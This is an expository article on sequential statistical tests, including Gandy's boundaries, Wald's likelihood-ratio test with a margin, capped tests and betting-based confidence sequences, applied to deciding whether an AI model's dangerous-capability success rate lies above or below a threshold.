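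To see why, suppose the models' true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Models with rates between 21% and 22% are 1% of the total, and by the lower bound they add at least about 43 runs to the average. Models between 20.5% and 21% are half as common but need about four times as many runs each, so they add about 86. Those between 20.25% and 20.5% add about 170. Each further halving of the distance to the 20% threshold doubles the contribution, so the sum grows without limit. In symbols, the average is at least a constant times the integral of 1/(p − c)² across the threshold, which diverges.

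The result holds for every rule with a resampling risk of at most ε at all rates, if ε is under 50%, and not only for Gandy's boundaries. A typical test can still be short, because a few extremely long tests are enough to make the average infinite. But anyone who applies such a rule routinely needs a cap on the number of runs, and Gandy imposes one when using the algorithm inside larger simulations. The alternative is to ask for less precision near the threshold. *Implementing Monte Carlo Tests with P-value Buckets* (Gandy, Hahn and Ding, 2017) does this by allowing a third answer for rates close to c.

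### An example: undecided at 1,000 draws, settled at 8,574

Gandy tries the algorithm on a small table of counts that other statisticians had used. The table sorts 39 observations by two characteristics, and the question is whether these are related. A standard approximation gives a p-value of 3.1%, but it may be inaccurate with so few observations. Simulating 1,000 random tables gives 4.1%, which is under the usual threshold of 5%. However, Gandy calculates that another analyst who repeated the simulation would have roughly an 8% chance of getting a value over 5%.

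He then runs the algorithm with c = 5%, ε = 0.1% and k = 1,000. After 1,000 draws it has reached neither boundary, and the final estimate is known only to lie between 2.7% and 8.0%, a range that includes the threshold. The algorithm stops at the lower boundary after 8,574 draws, with an estimate of 4.0%. The earlier answer was probably on the right side of the threshold, but 1,000 draws were too few to establish this with the chosen error bound.

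The number of draws needed to reach a decision varies by chance. In *R-package "simctest"*, a guide to the algorithm's software, Gandy and Rubin-Delanchy (2024) analyze the same table twice more. One attempt stops after 2,589 draws, and the other is still undecided after 10,000. The length of a single earlier test is therefore an unreliable basis for an evaluator's budget.

### A simpler rule from a confidence sequence

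Ding and colleagues propose a rule that needs no spending sequence and no recursive calculation. After each run, the evaluator calculates b, the binomial probability of exactly S successes in n runs at a true rate of c. The test stops as soon as

(n + 1) × b ≤ ε,

with the verdict "above" if the observed share of successes is over c and "below" if it is under c.

The reasoning goes back to an inequality that Herbert Robbins published in 1970. As in the Besag-Clifford example, picking the rate at random gives every count from 0 to n the same probability, 1/(n + 1). For ε = 5%, the rule stops when this probability is at least 20 times b, the probability of the observed count at the threshold. By Robbins's inequality, the chance that the rule ever stops is at most 1 in 20 if the true rate is c. The side-by-side argument then extends the guarantee to all other rates, as it does for Gandy's boundaries.

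After each run, the method also gives an interval for the success rate, made up of the rates that the same comparison has not ruled out. With probability at least 1 − ε, every one of these intervals contains the true rate. A series of intervals with this property is called a confidence sequence. The test stops when the current interval no longer contains c.

At a threshold of 20%, three straight successes have a probability of 0.8%, and 4 × 0.8% is 3.2%, so the simpler rule gives a verdict of "above" after three runs. Gandy's boundaries with k = 50 require four. If every run fails, the simpler rule needs 29 runs to give a verdict of "below", while Gandy's boundaries need 20. If exactly one run succeeds, the simpler rule needs 41 and Gandy's boundaries need 30.

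Both rules keep the chance of each wrong verdict within ε, but the simpler one stays much further below that limit. Ding and colleagues calculated how much of ε each rule uses in 50,000 draws with c = 5% and ε = 0.1%. Gandy's boundaries used 0.098% on each side. The simpler rule used 0.047% on the upper side and only 0.0045% on the lower side, and the imbalance grew at lower thresholds. In dangerous-capability tests, the simpler rule is therefore especially slow to clear a model, which protects against missed dangers but requires more runs on models that rarely succeed.

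In practice the difference in speed is moderate. Ding and colleagues applied both rules to a comparison of penguin numbers on islands with and without cats, repeating each test 10,000 times. The simpler rule needed 1,440 draws on average and Gandy's 1,131. In 15 tests on a series of sunspot counts, the simpler rule was faster only in the three shortest, which took fewer than 30 draws. Ding and colleagues call the simpler rule appealing in practice because it is easy to program and performs comparably, but they note that Gandy's decides slightly faster and lets the user control how the allowance is spread over the draws. Ease of programming may matter more when a draw takes a fraction of a second. When a run is hours of work by an AI agent, calculating Gandy's boundaries beforehand takes very little time compared with the runs, and saving even a few runs is worthwhile.

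Under both rules, an evaluator who can stop after any run needs more extreme results to reach a verdict than with the fixed test, where the results are checked only once. With the simpler rule, a test that lasts all 200 runs ends in "above" only with at least 60 successes and in "below" only with at most 21. The fixed test required at least 50 for "above" and at most 30 for "below".

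## Likelihood-ratio tests with a margin around the threshold

Gandy's boundaries can require thousands of runs when the true rate is near the threshold, because they must distinguish a rate of 20.1% from one of 20%. Most evaluators have little reason to care about that difference. If they would accept either verdict for rates close enough to 20%, they can use the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald published in 1945 and which usually stops much sooner. The range of rates for which either verdict is acceptable is the margin, or "indifference zone" in the statistical literature. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), an overview of methods that check a computer system by simulating it many times, sets the ends of this range at the threshold plus and minus a small amount.

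### Two rates and a running total

The evaluator picks one rate below the threshold, p₀, and one above it, p₁. After each run, the test compares how probable the results so far are at these two rates. With logarithms, this comparison becomes a running total that starts at zero:

- a success adds ln(p₁/p₀);
- a failure adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative.

The test stops with "above" when the total reaches ln((1 − ε)/ε), and with "below" when it reaches minus that amount. For ε = 5% the limits are 2.94 and −2.94, so the test stops once the results are 19 times as probable at one rate as at the other. An evaluator who wants different error bounds for the two answers, a for "above" and b for "below", sets the upper limit at ln((1 − b)/a) and the lower limit at ln(b/(1 − a)).

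Suppose the margin in the running example extends from 10% to 30%. A success is three times as probable at 30% as at 10%, so it adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the total. A failure subtracts 0.25. If the first three runs succeed, the total reaches 3.30 and the verdict is "above". After eleven straight failures the total is only −2.76, so the test continues. A twelfth brings it to −3.02, and the verdict is "below".

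In *On Using Truncated Sequential Probability Ratio Test Boundaries for Monte Carlo Implementation* (2007), Fay, Kim and Hachey write the same rule as two parallel lines that bound the count of successes. Here the evaluator stops and decides "above" once the count after n runs is at least 0.186n + 2.18, and "below" once it is at most 0.186n − 2.18. The first stopping points are as follows.

| Successes | "Above" if the model has this many by run | "Below" if the model has only this many at run |
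|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12 |
| 1 | – | 18 |
| 2 | – | 23 |
| 3 | 4 | 28 |
| 4 | 9 | 34 |
| 5 | 15 | 39 |

Wald's test is quicker here than Gandy's boundaries because its error bounds do not cover rates between 10% and 30%.

### Error bounds and average length

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives a short argument for the error bounds. If the true rate is 10%, "above" is the wrong decision. Every series of results that ends in "above" is at least 19 times as probable at 30% as at 10%, so the total probability of "above", summed over all these series, is also at least 19 times as high at 30%. That total cannot exceed 100% at 30%, so at 10% it is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. The same argument bounds the chance of deciding "below" when the true rate is 30%.

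That is slightly more than 5%, but Lehmann (2012), in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann*, shows that the two error probabilities add up to at most 10%, so at most one can exceed 5%. An evaluator who wants each to be at most 5% can use limits of ln 20, or 3.00, which moves a few of the stopping points by one run. The side-by-side argument from the previous section extends the bounds to every rate below 10% and every rate above 30%.

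The actual error rates tend to be smaller than the bounds, because the last run usually takes the total past the limit rather than exactly to it. In Lehmann's example, which tests a rate of 5% against one of 17%, the intended error rates are 5% and 10%, and the actual ones are 3.1% and 9.9%.

Wald's approximation for the average number of runs divides the average total at the end, here 2.65, by the average change per run, as Gandy's lower bound does. At a true rate of 30%, each run adds 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.154 on average, so the test takes about 17 runs. At a true rate of 10%, each run subtracts 0.116 on average, so the test takes about 23 runs.

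The test needs the most runs on average when the true rate is 18.6%, the slope of the two lines. At that rate the total has no tendency to rise or fall, so it reaches a limit only by chance. The estimated average is then the squared limit divided by the average squared change per run, 8.67/0.276, or about 31 runs.

These figures ignore the overshoot on the last run, so they are probably too low. In Lehmann's example, the same approximation gives averages of 30 runs at the lower rate, 25 at the upper rate and 39 at a rate in between. The exact values are 31.4, 30.0 and 46.8. Even with a correction of that size, Wald's test would compare well with a fixed-length test, which needs 41 runs for the same two rates and 5% errors and decides "above" at eight or more successes.

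### Why no test is faster at the two chosen rates

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved the optimality result behind Gandy's lower bound. Any other test whose error chances at p₀ and p₁ are no higher than those of Wald's test needs at least as many runs on average at each of those rates. The MIT notes call this "unexpectedly strong", since one might expect that a test could save runs at one rate by using more at the other.

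Lehmann's proof of the result assumes that each run has a cost, that each wrong verdict causes a loss, and that the true rate is either p₀ or p₁ with known probabilities. After any number of runs, the money already spent can't be recovered, and the supply of further runs is still unlimited. The evaluator therefore faces the same problem as at the start, except that the probability of p₁ has changed. So the best rule is to continue as long as this probability lies between two fixed limits. This rule is Wald's test, because the results affect the probability only through the likelihood ratio.

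The theorem requires runs that are independent and share one success rate, which repeated runs on a few tasks do not satisfy. It also covers only the average number of runs when the true rate is exactly p₀ or p₁. Lehmann thinks some other sequential test is probably better overall when the rate can take any value, though he expects Wald's test to beat the best test with a fixed number of runs in most cases. He gives the exception of separating 40% from 60% with error rates of 0.5%, where a fixed test needs 160 runs and Wald's test averages 170 if the true rate is 50%.

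Unlike Gandy's rule, the test always ends, whatever the true rate. The MIT notes prove that the chance of still being undecided falls at least exponentially with the number of runs. In the running example, six straight successes finish the test from any position, and a model with any chance of success will eventually produce six in a row. If the model never succeeds, the test ends at run 12.

### True rates inside the margin

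If the true rate is between 10% and 30%, the test still gives a verdict but does not keep the chance of a wrong one below 5%. Wald's approximation, which again ignores overshoot, gives the following values.

| True success rate | Chance of "above" | Chance of "below" | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 95% | 23 |
| 15% | 25% | 75% | 30 |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 30 |
| 25% | 85% | 15% | 24 |
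| 30% | 95% | 5% | 17 |

A model with a true rate of 25% is over the threshold, but the test returns "below" for it about 15% of the time. By choosing the margin, the evaluator has accepted that such a model may be cleared. A "below" verdict is good evidence against a rate of 30% or more, but much weaker evidence against 21%. Reporting it as "below 20%" without mentioning the margin overstates the result.

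The table also shows that a model at exactly 20% gets "above" more often than "below". This happens because the lines have a slope of 18.6%, and the approximate chances of the two verdicts are equal only at that rate. Fay and colleagues recommend choosing p₀ and p₁ so that the slope equals the threshold. With 30% as the upper rate, a lower rate of 12% does this. They show that, under Wald's approximation, such a test has the smallest possible worst-case risk of a wrong verdict, which is 50% at the threshold. Choosing rates the same distance above and below the threshold, as an earlier paper by Lock had suggested, is slightly worse.

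Fay and colleagues point out that different pairs of rates can produce exactly the same two lines if the error bounds also change. For example, the lines for 10% and 30% with 5% errors are also the lines for about 14% and 24% with 19% errors. An evaluator could describe the same test either way, and the description with the wider margin sounds more rigorous because its error figure is smaller. Readers of an evaluation report therefore need both the margin and the error bounds, or better, a table like the one above.

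### Choosing the margin

Narrower margins require many more runs. The table below uses 5% error rates and the same approximation. The last column gives the number of runs in a fixed-length test with a single cut-off.

| Margin | Straight successes for "above" | Straight failures for "below" | Average runs at the upper rate | Average runs at the lower rate | Worst average | Fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
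| 10% to 30% | 3 | 12 | 17 | 23 | 31 | about 40 |
| 15% to 25% | 6 | 24 | 78 | 89 | 136 | about 170 |
| 18% to 22% | 15 | 59 | 516 | 542 | about 860 | about 1,080 |

A narrow margin requires many runs even for models far from the threshold. The test classifies a model with a true rate of 30% as "above" after about 17 runs on average with the widest of these margins, but after about 117 with the narrowest, because each success then adds only 0.20 to the total.

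The same applies at the low thresholds evaluators might set for very severe hazards. The table *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution* lists average test lengths for error probabilities of 5% at the lower rate and 10% at the upper rate. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 1% against 10% takes 28 runs on average, a test of 1% against 5% takes 81, and a test of 1% against 2% takes 639.

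The evaluator can calculate how many runs each margin requires, but choosing a margin takes more than statistics. In a second article from 1945, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald left it to the investigator to decide "what risks of wrong decisions he can afford", and tied those risks to two chosen values of the unknown rate. For a dangerous capability, the upper rate is the lowest one at which the evaluator requires a 95% chance of catching the model. The lower rate is the highest one at which the developer can count on a 95% chance of being cleared. Both affect people outside the testing team, so whoever sets the threshold should probably also set the margin, before the first run.

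Car makers face a similar choice when they use Wald's test to show that driver-assistance systems are safe enough. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) criticizes an existing proposal because it derives the second hypothesis arbitrarily, even though that choice strongly affects how much testing is required. An evaluator under pressure to finish could use the same freedom to widen the margin until the test fits the budget.

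The margin can also lie below the threshold instead of around it. If clearing a model at 25% is unacceptable, the evaluator can test 10% against 20%. The chance of a wrong "below" is then about 5% or less at every rate from 20% upward, and the ambiguous results are limited to models between 10% and 20%, which may face unneeded safeguards. The test gives "below" after 25 straight failures instead of 12, and averages about 72 runs at a true rate of 10%, 60 at 20% and 106 at the worst-case rate. When a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, this seems a better use of runs than a margin centered on the threshold.

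### Capping the number of runs

Wald's test has no maximum length, and a single test can last far longer than average. As with Gandy's boundaries, the evaluator can safely stop at the end of the budget and report "undecided". If the evaluator instead forces a verdict, for instance by choosing the one whose line is nearer, the chance of error can rise by as much as the chance that the test reaches the end of the budget undecided.

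How much this matters depends on the width of the margin. With a cap of 200 runs and a margin of 10% to 30%, the chance of reaching the cap is well under 1% at any true rate. With a margin of 15% to 25%, more than a fifth of tests of a model near the threshold would be unfinished at run 200. With a margin of 18% to 22%, more than nine in ten would be unfinished, so the rule would mostly produce "undecided" for such models, or near-guesses if the evaluator insisted on an answer.

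Fay and colleagues designed a capped test for Monte Carlo p-values with a threshold of 5% and at most 9,999 draws. Their recommended stopping boundaries are those of a likelihood-ratio test between rates of 4% and 6.14%, with error rates of 0.01%. The test also stops as soon as the remaining draws can no longer change the decision. Because it always gives a verdict, its risk of a wrong one is about 50% when the true p-value is at the threshold.

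They tried the capped test on trends in cancer rates, where each draw required fitting a series of models. For bone and joint cancer, the full 9,999 draws took 24.6 minutes and gave a p-value of 0.31, while the capped test took 9.8 seconds and gave 0.37. For eye cancer, where the p-value was close to the threshold, the capped test still took 3.6 minutes, down from 24.7. The decisions were the same in all three of their examples. The capped test's estimates were less precise, but that matters little to an evaluator who only needs a decision.

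Other tests have a built-in maximum number of runs. The 2-SPRT, for example, uses a third rate between p₀ and p₁. It rejects p₀ and returns "above" once the results are 20 times as probable at the middle rate as at p₀. It rejects p₁ and returns "below" once they are 20 times as probable at the middle rate as at p₁. Whatever share of runs succeeds, the middle rate fits it better than at least one end of the margin does, so one of the two ratios must eventually reach 20. With a margin of 10% to 30% and a middle rate of 18.6%, the test must end by run 89. With a margin of 18% to 22%, it can take about 2,400 runs. To guarantee a verdict within 200 runs, the evaluator needs a margin of about 13.7% to 27.5%.

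*Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) compares the 2-SPRT with Wald's test on simulated measurements, with nominal errors of 5%. When the true value was halfway between the two hypotheses, Wald's test averaged 42 observations, but the longest test took 384. The 2-SPRT averaged 48 and never took more than 93, against a guaranteed maximum of 96. It also made fewer errors. When recalibrated to about the same error rate as Wald's test, it averaged 37 observations at the halfway point. When one of the hypotheses was true, it averaged 27, compared with 24 for Wald's test. Those three extra observations are worth accepting for a firm limit, especially for an evaluator who has to book computing time in advance.

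Robotics researchers have a similar problem, because people often have to reset the scene by hand after each attempt. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test for deciding which of two robot control programs succeeds more often. The researcher fixes the maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads the allowed error evenly over them. Before the first trial, a computer works out which pairs of success counts justify stopping. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the test gives no verdict. STEP resembles Gandy's spending sequence, but it compares two unknown rates instead of one rate and a known threshold.

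STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential methods, with the largest savings in difficult comparisons. In a simulated block-stacking task where one program never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time, STEP stopped after 199 trials per program, while two competing methods took 329 and 403. In easy comparisons it was sometimes a trial or two slower than its best competitor. Setting a generous maximum number of trials delayed the decision only slightly. In a towel-folding comparison, raising the maximum from 200 to 500 moved the decision from trial 21 to trial 23.

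But STEP could not compensate for too few trials. When a robot placed a carrot on a plate in 59% of trials under one set of conditions and 68% under another, 100 trials of each were not enough to determine which true success rate was higher. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a gap of this size would require a maximum of about 500 trials of each.

Scoring runs more finely may provide some of the remaining savings. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, gave robots credit for partial progress and needed up to 50% fewer trials than sequential tests that count only successes. This helps when comparing two systems, but an evaluator with a threshold of 20% successes could not simply switch to progress scores, because a model that never completes a task could still average 20% progress.

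### Claims that a capability is absent

Evaluators often want to report that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), observe that current practice readily shows what a model can do but seldom provides rigorous evidence of what it cannot do. They define "absent" as a success rate below a safety threshold, and their null hypothesis is that the rate is at or above the threshold. "Absent" therefore means the same as the verdict "below", and a claim of absence always refers to a stated rate.

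Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests for a fixed number of independent runs, then apply Wald's sequential test to the same problem. If the capability is absent, Wald's test needs up to 40% fewer runs on average with the same guarantees. This fits the running example, where a fixed test takes 41 runs and Wald's test takes about 23 at a true rate of 10%, or somewhat more with overshoot. *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2018) reports samples 20% to 30% smaller in tests at the 5% significance level when the null hypothesis is true, and more than 50% smaller at the 0.5% level.

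Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data from evaluations that developers and policymakers already rely on. They conclude that several widely cited negative findings are statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims, meaning that the evaluations had too few runs to have a good chance of establishing that the capability was absent, even if it really was.

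Ruling out a success rate of 20% at the 5% level takes at least 14 runs, all of them failures, so ten failures out of ten are not enough. Even a model with a true rate of 5%, well under the threshold, fails 14 times in a row only 49% of the time. An underpowered negative finding leaves the question of whether the model is dangerous about as open as it was before the test.

Evaluators also tend to test several capabilities at once, which gives them several chances to clear a model wrongly. If a model is at the threshold on ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a wrong "below", the chance of at least one wrong "below" is about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the error bound by the number of capabilities, so each of ten tests is allowed only a 0.5% chance of a wrong "below". In the running example, the evaluator would then need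 21 straight failures instead of 12, and the average test length at a true rate of 10% would rise from 23 runs to about 42. With the Simes correction, the evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with ε/10, the next with 2ε/10, and so on. This correction is easier to satisfy, but its basic form establishes only that at least one of the ten capabilities is absent, and it can fail if the results depend on each other in unfavorable ways.

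Whether a correction is necessary depends on what the evaluator does with the verdicts. If the developer releases the model only when all ten tests return "below", the release decision is safe enough without a correction, because a model with even one dangerous capability has to pass the test for that capability, which happens at most 5% of the time. An evaluator who publishes ten separate statements that a capability is absent does need a correction, because a reader may rely on any one of them alone.

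## Betting tests and confidence sequences

The rules described so far use boundaries set before the first run. A betting test lets the evaluator adjust the test as results come in, stop for any reason and resume later, while keeping the chance of a wrong verdict at or below ε.

### A gambler with one dollar

A gambler suspects that a model's success rate is below 20%. The null hypothesis is that the rate is 20% or more. The gambler starts with one dollar, cannot borrow, and before each run bets some of the money that the run will fail. Each dollar bet earns 25 cents if the run fails and is lost if it succeeds.

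At a true rate of 20%, this game is fair, because the gambler wins as much from four failures as they lose from one success. At higher rates, the gambler loses money on average. They can profit in the long run only if the rate is below 20%, so growing wealth is evidence against the null hypothesis. Statisticians call such a measure an e-process, meaning that its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most one at any stopping time.

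Jean Ville proved that if the null hypothesis is true, a gambler who starts with one dollar has at most an ε chance of ever reaching 1/ε dollars. With ε = 5%, the chance of ever reaching twenty dollars is at most 5%. Because of this result, known as Ville's inequality, a test that rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1/ε has at most an ε chance of rejecting it wrongly.

To see why, suppose the gambler plans to quit on reaching 20 dollars, or after 1,000 runs at the latest. Under the null hypothesis, the expected final wealth is at most one dollar, whatever the betting strategy. Wealth is never negative, so if the probability of reaching 20 dollars were above 5%, the expected final wealth would exceed one dollar. The probability is therefore at most 5%. This bound is the same for any limit on the number of runs, so it also holds without a limit.

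The inequality covers every run at once, so the reason for stopping doesn't matter. The evaluator may stop when the money runs out or a deadline arrives, and may resume a month later with the same wealth. The verdict "below" is safe if the evaluator gives it only after the wealth has reached 20.

### The wealth formula

Let X be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let λ be the size of the bet. Each run multiplies the gambler's wealth by one of these factors:

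- against the null hypothesis "p is at least c": 1 + λ(c − X), with λ between 0 and 1/(1 − c);
- against the null hypothesis "p is at most c": 1 + λ(X − c), with λ between 0 and 1/c.

The upper limits on λ keep the wealth from becoming negative. In the first game, each run multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(c − p) on average, which is at most 1 whenever p is at least c. The gambler can use all earlier results to choose a new λ for each run, but must choose it before seeing that run's result.

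Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, prove that every fair wealth process for testing whether an average equals a given value has this form, so an evaluator loses no generality by thinking in terms of bets. The formula also works for partial credit, with X anywhere between 0 and 1, but the threshold then applies to the average score rather than the share of successes.

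With c = 20%, the largest bet against "p is at least 20%" is λ = 1.25, which stakes all of the gambler's wealth. Each failure multiplies that wealth by 1.25, and a success reduces it to 0. The gambler has 18.2 dollars after 13 straight failures and 22.7 after 14, so the verdict after the 14th is "below". A test with 14 runs fixed in advance also requires every run to fail. But a single success leaves the gambler with nothing to bet on later runs, and a model with a true rate of 10% fails 14 times in a row only 23% of the time.

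A gambler who always stakes half the money never loses all of it, because a failure multiplies the wealth by 1.125 and a success multiplies it by 0.5. The wealth grows more slowly, however, and a record with no successes now takes 26 runs to reach 20 dollars. The gambler could also split the first dollar between the two strategies. The table shows the results for a record of eight runs with one success.

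| Run | Result | Stake everything | Stake half | Split between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | failure | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 2 | failure | 1.56 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| 3 | failure | 1.95 | 1.42 | 1.69 |
| 4 | failure | 2.44 | 1.60 | 2.02 |
| 5 | failure | 3.05 | 1.80 | 2.43 |
| 6 | success | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 7 | failure | 0 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| 8 | failure | 0 | 1.14 | 0.57 |

If all later runs fail, the gambler who stakes half reaches 20 dollars at run 33. The gambler who split the dollar reaches it at run 39, because the success wiped out half of the original bets. Without that success, the same gambler would have needed only 16 runs.

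### Choosing the bets

The size of a bet corresponds to a guess about the true rate. Staking half gives exactly the likelihood ratio between rates of 10% and 20%, and staking everything gives the ratio between 0% and 20%. Wald's test also uses a likelihood ratio, but with two limits and a margin.

Staking everything whenever the odds are favorable maximizes expected wealth but almost always ends in ruin. Gamblers therefore usually maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, which is called the Kelly criterion. By that standard, the best bet uses the true rate as its guess. If the true rate is 10%, staking half is best, and the logarithm of wealth grows by 0.037 per run on average, so wealth reaches 20 dollars in about 82 runs.

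After a wrong guess, the gambler can lose money even when the true rate is below 20%. At a true rate of 18%, for example, the gambler who always stakes half tends to lose money, and the chance that the wealth never reaches 20 dollars, however long the test runs, is about 86%. This gambler also tends to lose money at any other rate between about 14.5% and 20%, although near the lower end of this range the wealth will usually still reach 20 dollars at some point.

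One remedy, described in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), is to re-estimate the rate after each observation and use the estimate to set the next bet. In 10,000 simulations of 200 flips of a fair coin, a test that did this at a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly rejected fairness 3.1% of the time. An ordinary test with the same nominal rate, carried out at five points during the flips, did so 16.5% of the time.

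Another remedy is to split the first dollar evenly among all guesses between 0% and 20%. Some of the money is then always on a guess close to the truth, and any losses elsewhere are limited to the money placed there. The total wealth after n runs with S successes has a simple formula:

wealth = P(more than S successes in n + 1 runs at rate c) / (c × (n + 1) × b),

where b is the probability of exactly S successes in n runs at rate c. The probability in the numerator is close to 1 when successes are rare. A second gambler can spread a dollar over guesses from 20% to 100% and play the opposite game. The evaluator says "below" if the first gambler reaches 20 dollars and "above" if the second does. Only one of these verdicts can be wrong for a given model, so the chance of error is at most 5%.

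This also explains why the simpler rule by Ding and colleagues is slow to clear a model, especially at low thresholds. The rule amounts to waiting until a gambler who starts with one dollar, spread evenly over all rates from 0% to 100%, has 20 dollars. The gambler bets only a fifth of the first dollar on rates below a 20% threshold, and only a twentieth on rates below a 5% threshold.

A gambler's losses are weak evidence for the opposite verdict. For example, one success ruins a gambler who stakes everything, but it is little evidence that the rate is above 20%. To show that the rate is above 20%, the evaluator needs the second gambler.

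*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies e-processes to AI audits. It tests one hypothesis for the model and one for the auditor, and lets the auditor choose new test cases based on earlier results.

### Fischer and Ramdas's betting test

Fischer and Ramdas use bets to speed up the shuffling tests from which the Besag-Clifford rule comes. Before seeing each simulated statistic, the gambler bets on whether it will be an exceedance, meaning at least as large as the observed statistic. The null hypothesis is that the observed and simulated statistics are exchangeable, so the fair odds differ from those in the threshold game. Under this hypothesis, if L of the first t − 1 draws were exceedances, draw t will be an exceedance with probability (L + 1)/(t + 1). For example, after nine draws without an exceedance, the probability of one on the tenth is 1/11.

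They propose three main strategies:

- The aggressive strategy stakes everything on there being no exceedance. Its wealth is T + 1 after T draws without one, and zero after the first exceedance.
- The binomial strategy bets as if the exact p-value were a fixed small number, chosen in advance. At a significance level of 5%, they recommend 1/55, or about 1.8%.
- The binomial mixture strategy spreads the money over all p-values from zero up to a limit slightly below the significance level.

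At the 5% level, the aggressive strategy rejects the null hypothesis after 19 draws without an exceedance, and the binomial strategy after 44. The mixture needs 39 such draws if its limit is 4% and 77 if its limit is 4.9%, but it is certain to reject eventually whenever the exact p-value is below its limit. The ordinary Monte Carlo test and the Besag-Clifford rule almost always have some chance of failing to reject.

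The Besag-Clifford rule is a special case of this betting game. With h = 1, the aggressive strategy gives the same p-value as the rule when it stops. For larger h, Fischer and Ramdas work backward from the rule's decision to find bets that reproduce it, and they show that this is possible for any test based on the number of exceedances after a fixed number of draws.

The result is a Besag-Clifford p-value that remains valid if the analyst stops early. Fischer and colleagues explain it without betting. The analyst assumes the worst case, in which every further draw is an exceedance until there are h in total. After t draws with L exceedances, the p-value is h/(t + h − L). With h = 10 and a 5% level, the analyst can reject after 190 draws if none were exceedances, or after 195 if five were.

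In the running example, with h = 10 and a threshold of 20%, this version returns "below" at the 40th failure instead of always continuing to the 49th run. It gives the same verdicts as before, so its error rates are just as high.

### Why the two null hypotheses must be kept apart

An evaluator who applied Fischer and Ramdas's test directly to the threshold question would make serious errors. At a significance level of 20%, which the Besag-Clifford rule uses, the test stops when wealth reaches 5, and the aggressive strategy reaches this after four straight failures. But a model with a true success rate of 25% has a 32% chance of failing its first four runs, and the test would then clear it. In the threshold game, a verdict of "below" requires at least 14 straight failures.

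The two games have different payoffs because their null hypotheses allow different success rates. Under exchangeability, the success rate is the exact p-value, which could be anything from 0% to 100%, and a series of failures makes a low value more likely even if the null hypothesis is true. The odds adjust, so the gambler earns less from each further failure. Fischer and Ramdas show that even under the best strategy, the gambler's wealth eventually levels off. In the threshold game, the null hypothesis never allows a success rate below 20%, so the odds stay the same and the gambler's wealth can grow exponentially with a suitable bet.

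Stoepker and Castro therefore group this test with those whose guarantee holds only on average over datasets. The mixture is certain to reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is small, but this does not limit how often it wrongly rejects when the exact p-value is slightly above the significance level.

### How many draws the betting test saves

The test works well for its original purpose. Fischer and Ramdas simulated 2,000 medical trials with 1,000 patients each and allowed up to 1,000 shuffles per trial. At the 5% level, the binomial and mixture strategies detected real effects only slightly less often than the Besag-Clifford rule. They also needed far fewer shuffles when the effect was strong, because they can stop early to reject the null hypothesis. At the 1% level, the reduction in shuffles was smaller and the mixture strategy lost more power.

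They also reanalyzed a real trial in which 18 of 32 treated patients and 5 of 21 untreated ones had a successful outcome. The exact p-value is 2.6%. They repeated each test 1,000 times. The binomial strategy needed 85 draws on average and the mixture 147, and both rejected the null hypothesis every time. The Besag-Clifford rule with h = 10 took 200 draws and failed to reject three times. With h = 8 it took 160 draws and failed 16 times.

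In their simulations, the gambler also gave up when the wealth fell below the significance level. At 5%, a gambler with five cents left has to multiply the money by 400 to reach 20 dollars, which has a probability of at most 1 in 400 if the null hypothesis is true. Giving up saves draws but can miss a real effect. When Stoepker and Castro ran the mixture with this extra rule on a plant-growth experiment with an exact p-value of 2.4%, the test wrongly failed to reject the null hypothesis in 1.7% of attempts.

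If the budget ends when the wealth is 16, Fischer and Ramdas consider that reasonable evidence in itself, and the analyst can safely continue the test later. They also describe "stochastic rounding", in which the analyst draws a random number between 0 and 1 and rejects if the wealth is at least 20 times that number. A wealth of 16 would lead to rejection 80% of the time, and the total error rate would still be at most 5%. In their simulations, this recovered nearly all the lost power. Because the analyst may draw only once, after stopping, Fischer and Ramdas recommend the method only inside automated software that prevents cheating.

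The same trick would be valid for a threshold test, but it seems a poor way to decide whether a model is dangerous, because two evaluators with identical results could reach different verdicts from a random draw. Reporting "undecided" together with the wealth gives the developer more information.

### From bets to confidence sequences

So far each gambler has bet against one threshold. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build a confidence sequence by playing a separate game for every possible success rate m between 0% and 100%:

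1. In each game, the null hypothesis is that the true rate is exactly m. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against it.
2. After each run, the evaluator updates the wealth in every game.
3. The evaluator rules out every m whose gambler has reached 1/ε. The rates that remain form the confidence set.

One of these games has the true rate as its null hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, the gambler in that game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. So there is at least a 95% chance that the evaluator never rules out the true rate, however long testing continues. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate only at one sample size fixed in advance.

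The gambler doesn't know in advance whether the true rate is above or below m, so in the version that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call "hedged", the gambler splits the dollar and bets on both possibilities. The bets shrink as runs accumulate and are larger when the results vary little. Capping each bet at half or three-quarters of the maximum prevents ruin. In practice the evaluator checks a fine grid of rates, and with this strategy the rates not ruled out always form an interval.

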